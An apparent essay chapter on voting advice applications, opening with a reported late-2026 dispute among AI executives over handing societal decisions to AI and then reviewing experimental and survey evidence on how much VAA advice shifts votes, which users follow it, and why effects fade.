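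### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He writes that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI systems were truly aligned with human interests, refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". In November 2026, AI company leaders argued in public over whether people should ever give AI that control.

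*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a lecture that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave at Harvard in October, describes a widespread belief in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, quotes him as saying that people hold this belief "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Ball rejects the belief and argues that anyone who held it five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment and disempowerment by now. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who did expect an AI to end up ruling humanity. He told Teslo that this was "not my preferred outcome", but better than everyone dying.

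On 25 November the dispute turned to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

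Mills contrasted these remarks with statements by rival executives. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and wrote that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO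 pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Axios stood by its report after the reply, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, published on 5 December, the blogger Williams (2026) argued that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. OpenAI had meanwhile called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. All these companies sell AI systems to a wary public, and Anthropic had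 just listed its shares, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will build.

In public, the two chief executives hardly disagree about government. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern. Amodei distinguishes governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, for which he thinks more AI autonomy is often desirable. Voting advice is hard to classify as one or the other. Telling one person which party shares her views is a task, and she is free to ignore the answer. But if most of an electorate followed the same system's advice, its answers would largely decide who governs, although nobody had given it that authority.

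## Do votes follow the advice that applications give?

For years, surveys suggested that VAAs changed a great many votes, while most experiments found no effect. Newer experiments, which record the advice each person received, explain much of this conflict. They mostly find that the top-ranked party gains a few percentage points, largely from undecided voters.

### Why surveys exaggerate the effect

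The simplest method is to ask people after an election whether they used a VAA and whether they changed parties, and compare users with non-users. Many early studies did something like this. But people choose whether to use a VAA, and those who are happy with their usual party have less reason to use one than those who are dissatisfied. Suppose 30% of users switch parties and only 20% of non-users do. That gap could arise even if the advice had no effect, because people who were already about to switch were more likely to use a VAA.

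This problem, known as self-selection, also affects comparisons of turnout. People who follow politics are more likely both to fill in a VAA and to vote, so users would vote more often than non-users even if the tool had no effect on turnout.

Researchers tried to correct for self-selection in two main ways. Some surveyed the same people several times, which removes the effect of lasting differences, such as a general interest in politics, but not the effect of changes during the campaign. Losing faith in her party in the final month, for example, may lead a voter both to open a VAA and to switch parties. Others compared users with non-users of similar age, education and political interest, which works only if the survey asked about everything that affects both VAA use and voting.

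### What 22 studies found

*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, by Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, started with 1,230 papers available by September 2019 and combined 22 studies, covering 73,673 participants in nine countries. Across all designs, using a voting advice application was associated with 1.44 times the odds of changing vote choice (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.78).

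Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of non-users switch parties, their odds of switching are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.44 means users' odds are 1.44 times as high, or 0.36, so about 26.5% of them switch. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

The five experiments on vote choice produced a very different odds ratio of 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25). In the same example, 20.6% of users would switch instead of 20%, with a confidence interval of about 18% to 24%. For turnout, the odds ratio was 1.87 across all studies but 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) in experiments. The paper's introduction mistakenly swaps the two experimental estimates, as the results section and the confidence intervals show.

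Two studies of Switzerland's 2011 election illustrate how much the results depend on the method. In one study of 9,163 people, which corrected statistically for self-selection, the odds of changing one's vote were 1.93 times as high for users of voting advice applications as for non-users. In the other, an experiment with 1,775 people, the odds ratio was 0.76, meaning that users switched less often, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate increase.

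Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz also doubted some of the larger claims about turnout. Researchers had credited VAAs with raising turnout in one Dutch election by 6.8 percentage points across the whole electorate. By comparison, doorstep canvassing in Europe raises turnout by about 0.8 points among the people it reaches, and a typical VAA session lasts only a few minutes.

Self-selection is the obvious explanation for the gap between surveys and experiments, but the experiments may also have missed a real effect. The five experiments on vote choice were small (211 to 1,775 participants), and their odds ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.82. They also shared two weaknesses that could have hidden an effect.

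### Why an invitation is a weak test

Most of these studies were encouragement experiments, which randomly invite some people to use a tool and compare them with people who were not invited. Because the invitations are random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The weakness of this design is that some people ignore the invitation and others use a VAA without one, which is called non-compliance. In the Swiss experiment, 83% of the invited group used a VAA, but so did 69% of the uninvited group. In a German experiment that Germann and colleagues cite, the figures were 65% and 29%.

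If using the tool has the same average effect on everyone, the gap that researchers see between the groups is:

observed gap = effect of using the tool × (share of users among the invited − share among the others)

Suppose using a VAA makes people 5 percentage points more likely to switch. With the Swiss figures, the observed gap would be 5 × (0.83 − 0.69) = 0.7 points. In an experiment with about 1,800 people, of whom 18% switch parties, chance can easily produce a gap of 3.5 points in either direction, so the effect would almost certainly go undetected.

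Researchers can correct for non-compliance by dividing the observed gap by the difference in use, here 0.14, but this also increases the margin of error from 3.5 points to 25. The corrected figure describes only people who used the tool because of the invitation, and they may respond differently from the millions who look for a VAA on their own.

The second weakness is that researchers usually counted how many people switched parties, because they did not know which party the tool had recommended to each participant. As noted earlier, the average effect on switching can be zero even if many people follow the advice.

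### Equal switching, different destinations

Before the June 2024 European Parliament election, Frese and colleagues ran the largest encouragement experiment so far, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France. They invited a random half to use EuroMPmatch, a VAA that compares users' answers with how members of the European Parliament have voted, and surveyed everyone again after the election.

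The invitation had no statistically significant effect on turnout, vote switching or scores on either of two short knowledge quizzes. About 18% of people in each group switched away from the party they had preferred before the election. Correcting for non-compliance did not change the result.

This experiment is weaker evidence against an effect on switching than its size suggests. Only about 40% of the invited group used the tool, and 34% finished it. The researchers calculated that they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of one tenth of a standard deviation, which is a gap of just under 4 percentage points between the groups when 18% of people switch. To produce that gap, the tool would have to raise switching by nearly 10 points among the 40% who used it. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points among users.

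Frese and colleagues then found that parties gained votes from being ranked first. EuroMPmatch shows users their percentage agreement with each party. Two users might both have 70% agreement with the Liberals, while one has 71% agreement with the Greens and the other has 69%. The Greens rank first for one user and second for the other, even though the two users' views are about equally close to those of the Greens. If people like the first user vote Green noticeably more often than people like the second, the ranking is the likely reason.

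The researchers applied this reasoning to the whole sample with a regression discontinuity design. They plotted the probability that a user voted for a party against how far the party's score was from the score needed for first place. They then fitted a straight line on each side of that threshold and measured the jump between the lines. A party's chance of getting the user's vote jumped by 2 to 6 percentage points when it took first place, depending on how they defined the vote. In supplementary tests, the jump was particularly large when the top two parties differed clearly in ideology.

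The main estimate used parties at every distance from the threshold, including those far from first place, so the straight lines had to fit those cases too. With a narrower range, the result became less precise, and at about half the original range it was no longer statistically significant. The paper's 10,535 observations are pairs of users and parties, so a single person appears several times.

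The direction of the result is still credible, though its size is uncertain. The researchers committed to the analysis before they collected the data. They also tested false thresholds in the control group, where no jump should appear, and found none. They disclosed that one of them, Simon Hix, had helped develop EuroMPmatch.

The two findings are compatible, because a VAA can change which parties switchers choose without changing how many people switch. Imagine 100 voters, 18 of whom will change parties with or without a VAA. Six of the 18 would choose the party closest to their views without a VAA, and ten would do so with one. The switching rate is 18% either way, but four more people vote for the party closest to their views. Frese and colleagues favour this explanation in *Quality Not Quantity*.

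The same numbers could also arise from two opposite effects. Three wavering voters might stay with their party because the VAA ranked it first, while three others leave theirs because it ranked another party first. Switching would again be 18%, but top-ranked parties would have six more votes than without the tool. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what the VAA would have advised each person, including those who never saw its advice.

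### The 2024 UK experiment

Germann and colleagues designed their experiment on the UK general election of July 2024 to provide that information. They recruited participants from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. About three weeks before the election, 3,964 people answered the first survey. About a week later, 3,350 of them returned, and the researchers sent a random half to a VAA called WhoGetsMyVote, which has 25 policy statements.

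To continue the survey and get paid, people in this group had to enter a code that appeared 30 seconds after their VAA result, so 99.7% of them completed the tool. This almost eliminated the problem of ignored invitations. The control group answered the same 25 questions inside the survey but saw no result. Their answers let the researchers work out which party the tool would have ranked first for each person. Since both groups had thought about the same issues, any difference between them should come from seeing the result.

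The researchers questioned both groups immediately, about three days later, and just after the election. The table shows how much more the VAA group favoured their top-ranked party than the control group favoured the party that would have ranked first for them.

| Effect on the top-ranked party | Immediately | About 3 days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the party seems on policy (0–10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
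| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0–10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Intended vote, then actual vote | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points (not significant) |
| Actual vote, undecided voters only | – | – | +6.7 points |
| Actual vote, decided voters only | – | – | about 0 |

Immediately after people saw their result, the share intending to vote for the top-ranked party was 3.7 percentage points higher. By election day the effect had fallen to 1.6 points, with a p-value of 0.14. That corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect on actual votes or with one as large as the initial effect.

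The tool did not change the votes of people who already had a clear vote intention before they used it. Among people without one, the top-ranked party gained a statistically significant 6.7 points. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, but it was one of several between subgroups, so the exact figure needs replication.

Decided voters showed no lasting change in their votes, which supports the minimal-effects argument because such a change would have been the strongest evidence against it. The results also support the shortcut argument, because the people who had the most use for the advice were the ones who acted on it.

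British voters may be less free to follow a VAA's advice than voters elsewhere. Only the candidate with the most votes wins a seat, which gives supporters of small parties a strong reason to vote tactically. About 14% of participants said they did. When the researchers replaced those participants' votes with their preferred parties, the effect after the election rose from 1.6 to 3.0 points and became significant. The effect may therefore be larger under proportional systems, which are common where VAAs are most popular, but the UK data cannot confirm this.

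Germann and colleagues also analysed their data as earlier experiments had, by counting how many people switched parties, regardless of what the tool had told them. They found no effect at any point, even among undecided voters, although the same participants had moved towards the party the tool ranked highest for them. This is strong evidence that some of the earlier null results came from the choice of outcome measure.

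The UK experiment does not support the large effects reported in the survey studies. It also found no effect on turnout, and neither did Frese and colleagues. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, by Benesch, Heim and colleagues, studied the introduction of a Swiss voting advice application in different cantons at different times and likewise found no effect on turnout.

### Effects among ordinary users

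People paid to complete a VAA may read the result more carefully than ordinary users do. To check, Germann and colleagues ran a second experiment inside the public version of WhoGetsMyVote, which people used about 125,000 times before the same election. In this timing experiment, they randomly assigned users to report their preferences before or after seeing the advice.

One advantage of the design is that participants chose to use the tool for their own reasons. Its main drawback is that everyone eventually sees the advice, so the researchers can measure the effect only in the minute or so after one group sees it and before the other does.

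Among about 29,000 users of the public tool, seeing the advice made people more willing to vote for the top-ranked party, but the increase was about half as large as in the panel. Adjusting for differences in age, education, political interest and whether people had already decided closed only a little of the gap. The researchers think lower attention is probably a key reason for the rest. The public tool did not collect vote intentions, so it is an assumption that the effect on votes would also be half as large.

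Earlier timing experiments found effects of a similar size. *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?* (Germann, Mendez and Gemenis, 2023) reports six, all run in 2019 in VAAs for the European elections in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK, and for the UK general election that December. These tools gave each party a score from −100 to +100 and showed scores above 40 in green as a strong match. Seeing a strong match raised users' likelihood of voting for that party by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A bad match generally lowered it by about as much.

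The consistency across countries is more persuasive than any single estimate. All six experiments showed a statistically significant shift toward the advice, and the results for the two British elections were almost identical.

Only about 20% to 44% of users answered the question that popped up after their result, and those who did may have been unusually engaged. The researchers therefore showed the control group a similar pop-up with an unrelated question and compared only people who responded. This makes the comparison fair, but the result may not apply to people who closed the page. A half-point rise on a likelihood scale also may not change a vote, since someone who moves from 3 to 3.5 for the Greens will probably still vote for the party she rates at 8.

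In *The Effects of VAA Advice on Voters*, Tromborg and Jensen asked about vote intentions in two timing experiments on a major news website in Denmark. They described the effects as "surprisingly large", especially in less prominent elections.

### An exception in Cyprus

An experiment in Cyprus found no movement towards better-matched parties. *The power of alignment* (Ioannidis, 2025) analysed 17,349 people who used the Choose4Cyprus VAA in the days before the parliamentary election of May 2021. About 30% of them stated their vote intention before seeing any results. The others stated it after seeing either a party ranking or one of three maps that placed the user and the parties along two political dimensions.

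People who had seen their results were no more likely to choose a party close to their views, or to choose the top-ranked party. They also weren't significantly more likely to abandon the party they voted for in 2016. Ioannidis tested the finding about closeness with several statistical methods and got the same result each time.

The advice also made people more likely to name a party they intended to vote for. Of those who saw the party ranking first, 74.1% named one, compared with 63.3% of the control group. Ioannidis interprets this as a 10.8-point increase in intended turnout. But he grouped undecided people with those who planned to stay at home, so some or all of the increase may come from undecided people settling on a party. That would fit the UK results, in which undecided voters responded to the advice but overall turnout did not change.

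It also makes the finding about closeness harder to interpret. Suppose a third of the people who named a party in each group named their top-ranked one. That would be 24.7% of everyone who saw the ranking and 21.1% of everyone in the control group. Top-ranked parties would have gained 3.6 points overall, but a comparison limited to people who named a party would show no change. These shares are invented and do not prove that the advice worked in Cyprus, but the example shows that a tool can bring in votes for the top-ranked party without improving the average match among people who have chosen a party.

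Cypriot voters have only one vote, but Ioannidis also asked which party people would choose if they had a second. Among those who had seen the ranking, 54.7% named a second party, compared with 42.3% of the control group. People who saw the ranking or one of the maps also picked second parties that were closer to their own views. Ioannidis suggests that loyalty and other long-standing ties determine people's real vote, while they are freer to follow policy in a hypothetical one. The British results without tactical voting are similar. In both countries, advice had more effect on how people would like to vote than on how they actually voted.

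### How quickly the influence fades

In the UK panel, the effect on how close the top-ranked party seemed fell by half within three days and by two thirds by the end of the election, about 13 days after people used the tool. The effect on willingness to vote for the party declined at a similar rate. People may have forgotten the result, or other campaign news may have crowded it out.

In a longer experiment, described in *Closing the information gap in competitive authoritarian regimes?*, Andı, Çarkoğlu and Banducci (2023) interviewed a representative sample of Istanbul's adults face to face before and after the local elections of March 2019. They showed a random half of the sample a political map with the person's own position and the candidates' positions. Seeing the map changed which candidate people favoured, mainly among centrists, but the effects faded within two months.

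The advice moved different groups of voters in different directions. According to the University of Exeter's *Influence of voting advice web tools is limited during elections*, centrists who saw the map were less likely to say they would vote for the government alliance, while support for the opposition candidate fell among far-right voters. These shifts partly offset each other, so the net change between the two sides was smaller than the total change.

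Istanbul was an unusual setting because the contest was mainly between two candidates, and the electoral council annulled the opposition's narrow victory and ordered a new election. Voters had plenty of fresh news that could displace what they had learned from a map. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the immediate effects in the timing experiments last.

The effect only has to last until the vote to influence an election result. The British participants used the tool 9 to 13 days before the election. Someone who consults a VAA on the morning she votes has no time to forget its advice, so the immediate effect of 3.7 points may predict her behaviour better than the later effect of 1.6 points, though none of these studies tested this directly.

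The fading matters more for the argument about gradual disempowerment, which requires people to become more dependent over the years. One session with a VAA doesn't appear to have that effect. But these experiments measured the effects of one use in one campaign, and Germann and colleagues say they can't tell whether people still think differently about politics at the next election.

### Learning or deference?

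People who moved towards the top-ranked party may have learned something about it, or they may just have accepted the recommendation. The UK experiment gives some evidence about which happened, because it measured both what people believed about the parties and whether they would vote for them. Immediately after seeing their result, people saw the top-ranked party as 1.2 points closer to them on policy than before, but their willingness to vote for it rose by only 0.6 points.

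If they had treated the ranking as an instruction, their willingness to vote for the party should have risen at least as much as their belief that it was close to their own views. The smaller increase suggests they took the result as information and weighed it against other things, such as the party's leader, its record and its chance of winning. A voter might learn that the Liberal Democrats are closest to her and still prefer Labour because only Labour can win her seat.

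Evidence from the Czech Republic agrees. Before the 2025 parliamentary election, Uldrijan, Staněk and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Influence Political Behaviour?*, had a representative sample of 1,209 adults complete a VAA and varied what they knew when they answered questions about the parties. People revised their estimates of how much they agreed with each party, but their willingness to vote for any of them generally did not change. The tool influenced vote choice only when people changed their minds about how much they agreed with a party. Its influence therefore seems to depend on a change of belief, as we would expect if people were learning from it.

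But people can also take a belief on trust. A user sees the Greens at the top of a bar chart and concludes that she is close to them. She won't know the reasons unless she opens the comparison of positions, and Germann and colleagues note that many VAA users never do. She may be deferring to the tool about which party is closest, even if she makes up her own mind about how to vote.

Tests of factual knowledge give mixed results on whether users learn the reasons. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four studies of what people knew about party positions. Together, these showed a small improvement, not clearly different from zero, although the one experiment among them, in Germany in 2017, did find a gain. Frese and colleagues invited people to use EuroMPmatch, which contained all the answers to their quizzes, but this group scored no better than the control group. However, most of those invited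 had not completed the tool, and they took the quizzes several weeks later.

The jump at the ranking threshold is the best evidence in these studies for something like deference. A voter who weighed the reasons would treat parties with 71% and 69% agreement as nearly tied, yet ranking first gave a party an extra 2 to 6 percentage points of the vote. Some people seem to have responded to the order of the list as well as to the information in it.

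That could still involve learning, if seeing a party ranked first prompted people to read more about it and they liked what they found. Deference is only one part of influence, so it can't account for more votes than the advice changed in total. In the UK panel, top-ranked parties gained about four votes for every 100 participants at the peak, and about seven for every 100 undecided voters on election day. Neither that experiment nor the European one gave anyone a false ranking and then corrected it, a test that would show how many of those voters had relied on the recommendation alone.

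## Which voters follow, check or distrust the advice

Voting advice affects some users much more than others, which the average effect does not show. In the UK experiment, undecided voters moved towards their top-ranked party and decided voters did not. An advisor's influence therefore depends on who consults it and what they want from it.

### Checkers, seekers and doubters

Researchers usually sort VAA users into three types, first identified during the Dutch parliamentary election of 2012. About a minute after users of Kieskompas reached their result, a short questionnaire popped up, and 53,617 of the 694,387 users answered it. They reported why they had used the tool, whether they had decided how to vote, how well they understood politics, whether they thought it mattered which party they chose, and how closely they were following the campaign.

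The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of hidden groups to explain why certain answers tend to occur together. In a follow-up, van de Pol, Kamoen and colleagues (2018), in *Same but different*, describe three groups:

- Checkers (58%) followed the campaign most closely, and 54% of them had already decided how to vote. Most wanted to see whether their favourite party agreed with them or to take an entertaining test. Only 3% wanted to work out whom to vote for.
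- Seekers (32%) had rarely decided. Almost two thirds were choosing between a few parties, and their most common reason for using the tool was to make that choice.
- Doubters (10%) tended to think the parties were so similar that their vote made no difference. They had no typical reason for using the tool.

The types overlap. Among checkers, 43% were still deciding between a few parties, and 29% of seekers mainly wanted to check a favourite party. The 58% figure for checkers also can't be generalized to all Dutch voters, because fewer than 8% of Kieskompas users answered the questionnaire, and people who volunteer to answer more questions about politics are probably unusually interested in it.

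The mix of types also changes from one election to another:

| Dutch election | Doubters | Seekers | Checkers | All users who mainly wanted to choose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2012 | 10% | 32% | 58% | 17% |
| Municipal councils, 2014 | 15% | 49% | 37% | 34% |
| European Parliament, 2014 | 11% | 41% | 48% | 32% |
| Provincial councils, 2015 | 10% | 36% | 55% | 25% |
| Water authorities, 2015 | 16% | 52% | 32% | 52% |

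Water authorities are regional bodies that manage flood defences and water supplies. Few people follow their politics, and only 14% of Kieskompas users had decided how to vote in that election. Someone who checks her party in a national election may well be a seeker when she votes for a water authority, although the surveys did not follow the same people across elections. Advice seems to have the most potential to influence votes in the elections voters know least about.

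Checkers tend to use the tool when it first appears, while many seekers use it on election day or the day before. In the water authority elections, more than half of all visits came in the last three days. The effects of advice fade within days, but the people most open to advice often consult the tool when those effects have the least time to fade before the vote.

### What Danish users clicked on

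The Dutch types depend on what people reported about themselves. In the Danish tracking study, Jensen and colleagues also recorded what people clicked on. They used quotas for gender, age, region and education, so their 1,011 participants resembled the adult population more closely than the Dutch volunteers did. More than a third of those who could remember whether they had used a VAA before had never done so. The study therefore shows how an average Dane would use one, and people who seek one out may use it differently.

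Checking their own party was the main reason for 34% of the Danes and 39% of all Dutch respondents. The Dutch figure of 58% is the size of a whole group, so it can't be compared with the Danish 34%. The countries differed more on entertainment, the main reason for 28% of the Dutch and 12% of the Danes. Jensen and colleagues could not tell whether the country, the year or the type of sample explained this difference.

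People's stated reasons were a poor guide to what they did. According to *Supplementary Material for "Exploring Their Options?"*, 60% of those who said they wanted to check their own party opened that party's profile, a page listing its position on every statement. So did 58% of those who wanted to learn about the parties' opinions and the same share of those who wanted an interesting test. Only people looking for a party to vote for had a lower rate, 43%, and many of them had no party to look up.

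The design also forced some of this behaviour, because users had to stay on the results page for at least 30 seconds and open at least one party's profile to continue the survey. The 72.5% who opened exactly one profile therefore include people who would otherwise have opened none. Opening more than one, as 27.5% did, is better evidence of curiosity because the survey didn't require it.

Being paid may have had the opposite effect, because participants received no extra money for exploring and some may have clicked through faster than a voter with a real decision to make. Jensen and colleagues therefore think their figures probably understate how much people explore in real life. The newspaper also ran this VAA between elections, when less was at stake.

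The study's figure for checking is also too low because it includes the users, about a fifth of the sample, who had no intended party to check. Of all users, 55% opened the profile of the party they had intended to vote for. Among the 807 who had such a party, the share was close to 70% (0.55 × 1,011 ÷ 807). Checking one's own party was therefore very common among people who had one, whatever reason they gave for using the tool.

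Fewer people examined the advice itself. Although users had to open at least one party's profile, 47% never opened the profile of the party the tool recommended. Only 12% read any party's written explanation of its positions. Some of those who didn't open the recommended party's profile may have accepted the recommendation without question, while others may have dismissed it at a glance, and the clicks look the same in both cases.

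### Interest, certainty and education

People who are less interested in politics are more likely to want a recommendation but less likely to have used a VAA. The Danish data show both patterns:

| Interest in politics | People in the sample | Had used a VAA before | Mainly wanted to find out whom to vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all interested | 95 | 48% | 46% |
| Not very interested | 336 | 60% | 31% |
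| Somewhat interested | 416 | 67% | 19% |
| Very interested | 161 | 66% | 14% |

Multiplying across each row gives a rough count of the people who both use VAAs and want a recommendation from them. For the least interested group, this is 95 × 0.48 × 0.46, or about 21 people. The other groups come to about 62, 53 and 15, so the two middle groups make up about three quarters of the total, mainly because they are so large. These counts assume that VAA users gave the same mix of reasons as others with the same level of interest.

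Jensen and colleagues summarise earlier research that points the same way. It found the strongest effects among people interested enough in politics to use a VAA but not enough to follow political news and debates closely. If AI advisors reached people who never use a VAA, those least interested in politics could account for more of the total effect.

Undecided voters are the most likely to want a recommendation, but not the most likely to read the parties' explanations. In the Danish study, 46% of them mainly wanted to find out whom to vote for, compared with 13% of people who were very certain of their choice. Yet only 11% of the undecided read a party's written explanations, about the same as among the very certain. People who had a party in mind but were not at all certain about it explored the most: 41% opened several profiles, and 18% read explanations.

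This makes the UK result for undecided voters harder to interpret. The people whose votes changed most may not have looked closely at the reasons for the advice. However, the two studies used different tools in different countries, and neither linked clicks to actual votes.

Studies disagree about how education and political knowledge affect voters' responses to the advice. *VAAs as sources of volatility and fragmentation*, a study of Dutch municipal elections, cites earlier research that found larger effects on less educated and less informed users. It also cites a study in which the people most likely to switch were younger voters who knew enough to make sense of the advice. These findings conflict only in part, since voters may need some political knowledge to understand a result, but those who know a lot may learn nothing new from it.

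Wurthmann, Hagemann and Marschall (2025), in *Low Education, Low Impact?*, analysed a survey of 667 people who had used Wahl-O-Mat before Germany's 2021 federal election. About 49% agreed that it had reinforced their choice, and 9% that they were likely to change their vote because of the result. Education had no direct effect on whether people reported changing their vote.

They did find an indirect effect through learning. After they adjusted for differences such as age, political interest and party attachment, less educated users were more likely to say the tool had helped them see differences between the parties. People who said this were also more likely to say they would change their vote. Multiplying the two links gives the size of the indirect effect:

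0.317 × 0.267 ≈ 0.085

That is less than a tenth of a point on a five-point agreement scale. A similar path through learning about individual party positions was 0.071. Before the adjustments, the two education groups reported learning almost the same amount.

These results are weak evidence that learning caused the change. People reported what they had learned and how the tool had influenced them in the same survey, so someone who liked Wahl-O-Mat may have credited it with both. Users may also credit the tool with a switch they would have made anyway, or fail to notice its effect. Research that van de Pol and colleagues cite suggests that people who already know a lot about politics may learn the most from VAAs, the reverse of what the German respondents reported.

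The tool's design may matter as much as the user's schooling. Garzia and colleagues describe an experiment in Flanders in which a standard VAA did not improve young people's knowledge of party positions, but a version made for them did. A group that seems slow to learn from advice may have received it in a form that didn't suit them.

### When the advice is unwelcome

Most people who already have a party in mind can expect a VAA to recommend a different one. In the Danish study, the tool ranked people's intended party first in only 19% of cases, or about 24% after leaving out people who had no party in mind.

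If even half of them had followed the ranking, more than a third of people with a party would have switched after a few minutes' use. None of the experiments described earlier found a switching rate close to that, so most people must have some way of dealing with a result they don't like.

Some researchers explain voters' reactions by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they hold beliefs that conflict. Israel, Gast and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance and the Effects of Voting Advice Applications on Voting Behaviour*, applied the idea to VAAs in a laboratory experiment with 100 people before the 2014 European elections. A Labour supporter who learns that the Greens agree with her more than Labour does could reduce the conflict by switching parties. She could also decide that the tool asked about the wrong issues, or that agreement on issues matters less to her than Labour's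 leader.

*Do voters follow the recommendations of voter advice application websites?* (Krouwel, Wall and Vitiello, 2014) found that advice influenced votes when it favoured a party the user was already seriously considering. The study combined Kieskompas's records of the advice people received before the 2010 Dutch election with surveys from before the advice and after the vote. In *Voters can be influenced by voter advice websites*, the same researchers write that they could detect an effect only for parties users were already seriously considering. They found little evidence that many users blindly follow advice that goes against their existing loyalties.

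Other studies found that people are more likely to switch their vote when the advice conflicts with their preferences. *The Impact of VAAs on Vote Switching*, by Talukder, Uyttendaele and colleagues, reports this for Belgium's 2019 election, and *VAAs as sources of volatility and fragmentation* cites similar work by Israel, Marschall and Schultze.

The two findings are consistent if voters choose from a shortlist. Suppose a Dutch voter leans towards Labour but is also considering GreenLeft. If the tool puts GreenLeft first, the advice conflicts with her first choice but names a party she is already considering, so she may switch. If it puts Geert Wilders's anti-immigration Party for Freedom first, she is more likely to blame the tool. Advice that puts Labour first gives her no reason to switch, though it may make her surer of her choice.

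The Dutch evidence is limited because nobody randomly assigned the advice. A voter who is starting to favor GreenLeft may answer policy questions as its supporters do, so the tool recommends a party she was already about to choose. The researchers also warned that their sample was not representative, and Krouwel runs the company behind Kieskompas. The finding that people resist distant parties is easier to trust than the size of the effect for parties on the shortlist.

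A clearer result may overcome some of this resistance. Ioannidis, Mendez and Triga found in *Beyond Average Effects*, using experiments across five countries, that high-quality advice had stronger effects than ambiguous recommendations. The difference was greatest when the advice challenged people's existing preferences. People seem to find an unwelcome result easier to dismiss when it is unclear.

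Voters can also take the advice seriously without following it exactly. Talukder and colleagues subtitled their Belgian study "More Switchers, but Making Their Own Choices". A voter who doesn't like the first party on her list may choose the second, or reconsider one she had forgotten. The advice would then have influenced her vote without her deferring to it, and studies that count only gains for the top-ranked party would miss that influence.

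Trying another tool is also common, at least in Austria, where 70% of VAA users in 2024 had used more than one. Each tool has its own statements and scoring rule, so a second one may put a different party first. Some people may want a second opinion, some may keep trying tools until one names the party they wanted, and others may just enjoy the questionnaires. The Austrian figure doesn't show how many users had each motive.

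### Party loyalty and group identity

Studies generally find that people with weak party ties are more likely to follow advice, but results differ for people with strong ties. In Cyprus, advice did not bring people's intended votes closer to their policy views, though it did influence which party they would choose if they had a second vote. A field experiment in Northern Ireland found limited movement.

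Most of Northern Ireland's large parties belong to one of two blocs. Unionist parties want it to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalist parties want a united Ireland. Unionist voters come largely from the Protestant community and nationalist voters from the Catholic community, so voting for the other bloc can mean breaking with family and neighbours as well as a party. A VAA might weaken bloc voting by drawing attention to taxes, hospitals and other issues that don't divide voters along the same lines.

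*Does receiving advice from Voter Advice Applications (VAAs) affect public opinion* (2018) reports that people's party preferences were somewhat more closely related to their political views after they received advice. But the advice did not weaken the link between party support and ethno-national group, and it had no visible effect on overall support for either bloc.

One explanation is that people moved between parties within their own bloc. A left-wing nationalist, for example, might come to prefer a different nationalist party without considering a unionist one. Equal numbers of people could also have crossed between the blocs in each direction, leaving the totals unchanged, but that would probably have weakened the link between group and party, and the experiment found no such weakening. Group identity seems to have limited which parties people would consider, while leaving them free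 to choose among those.

The left and right blocs are looser in Denmark, but most users there also stayed on their own side. Of those with a party in mind, 74% opened profiles only from its bloc, 19% looked at both blocs and 7% looked only at the other one. But among people who opened several profiles, 60% looked at both. Reading about an opposing party has no social consequences, so probably fewer people would vote for one than opened its profile.

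### What people say about trust and what they do

The names of the user types can misleadingly suggest distrust of the advice. Doubters mainly doubted that it mattered which party they chose. The Austrian study added a fourth type, skeptics, who were dissatisfied with the political system, leaned to the right and tended to use only one VAA. A person can distrust politicians and still believe that a questionnaire has matched her correctly, and she may even prefer its result to the politicians' own account of what they stand for.

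The four later Dutch elections give a more direct sign of distrust, because people could answer that their main reason for using the tool was to check whether it made sense. Only 3% to 6% chose this answer, including 1% or 2% of seekers and 6% to 11% of checkers. The people most likely to act on the advice were therefore among the least likely to be testing it. Others may also have tested it, since people could give only one main reason.

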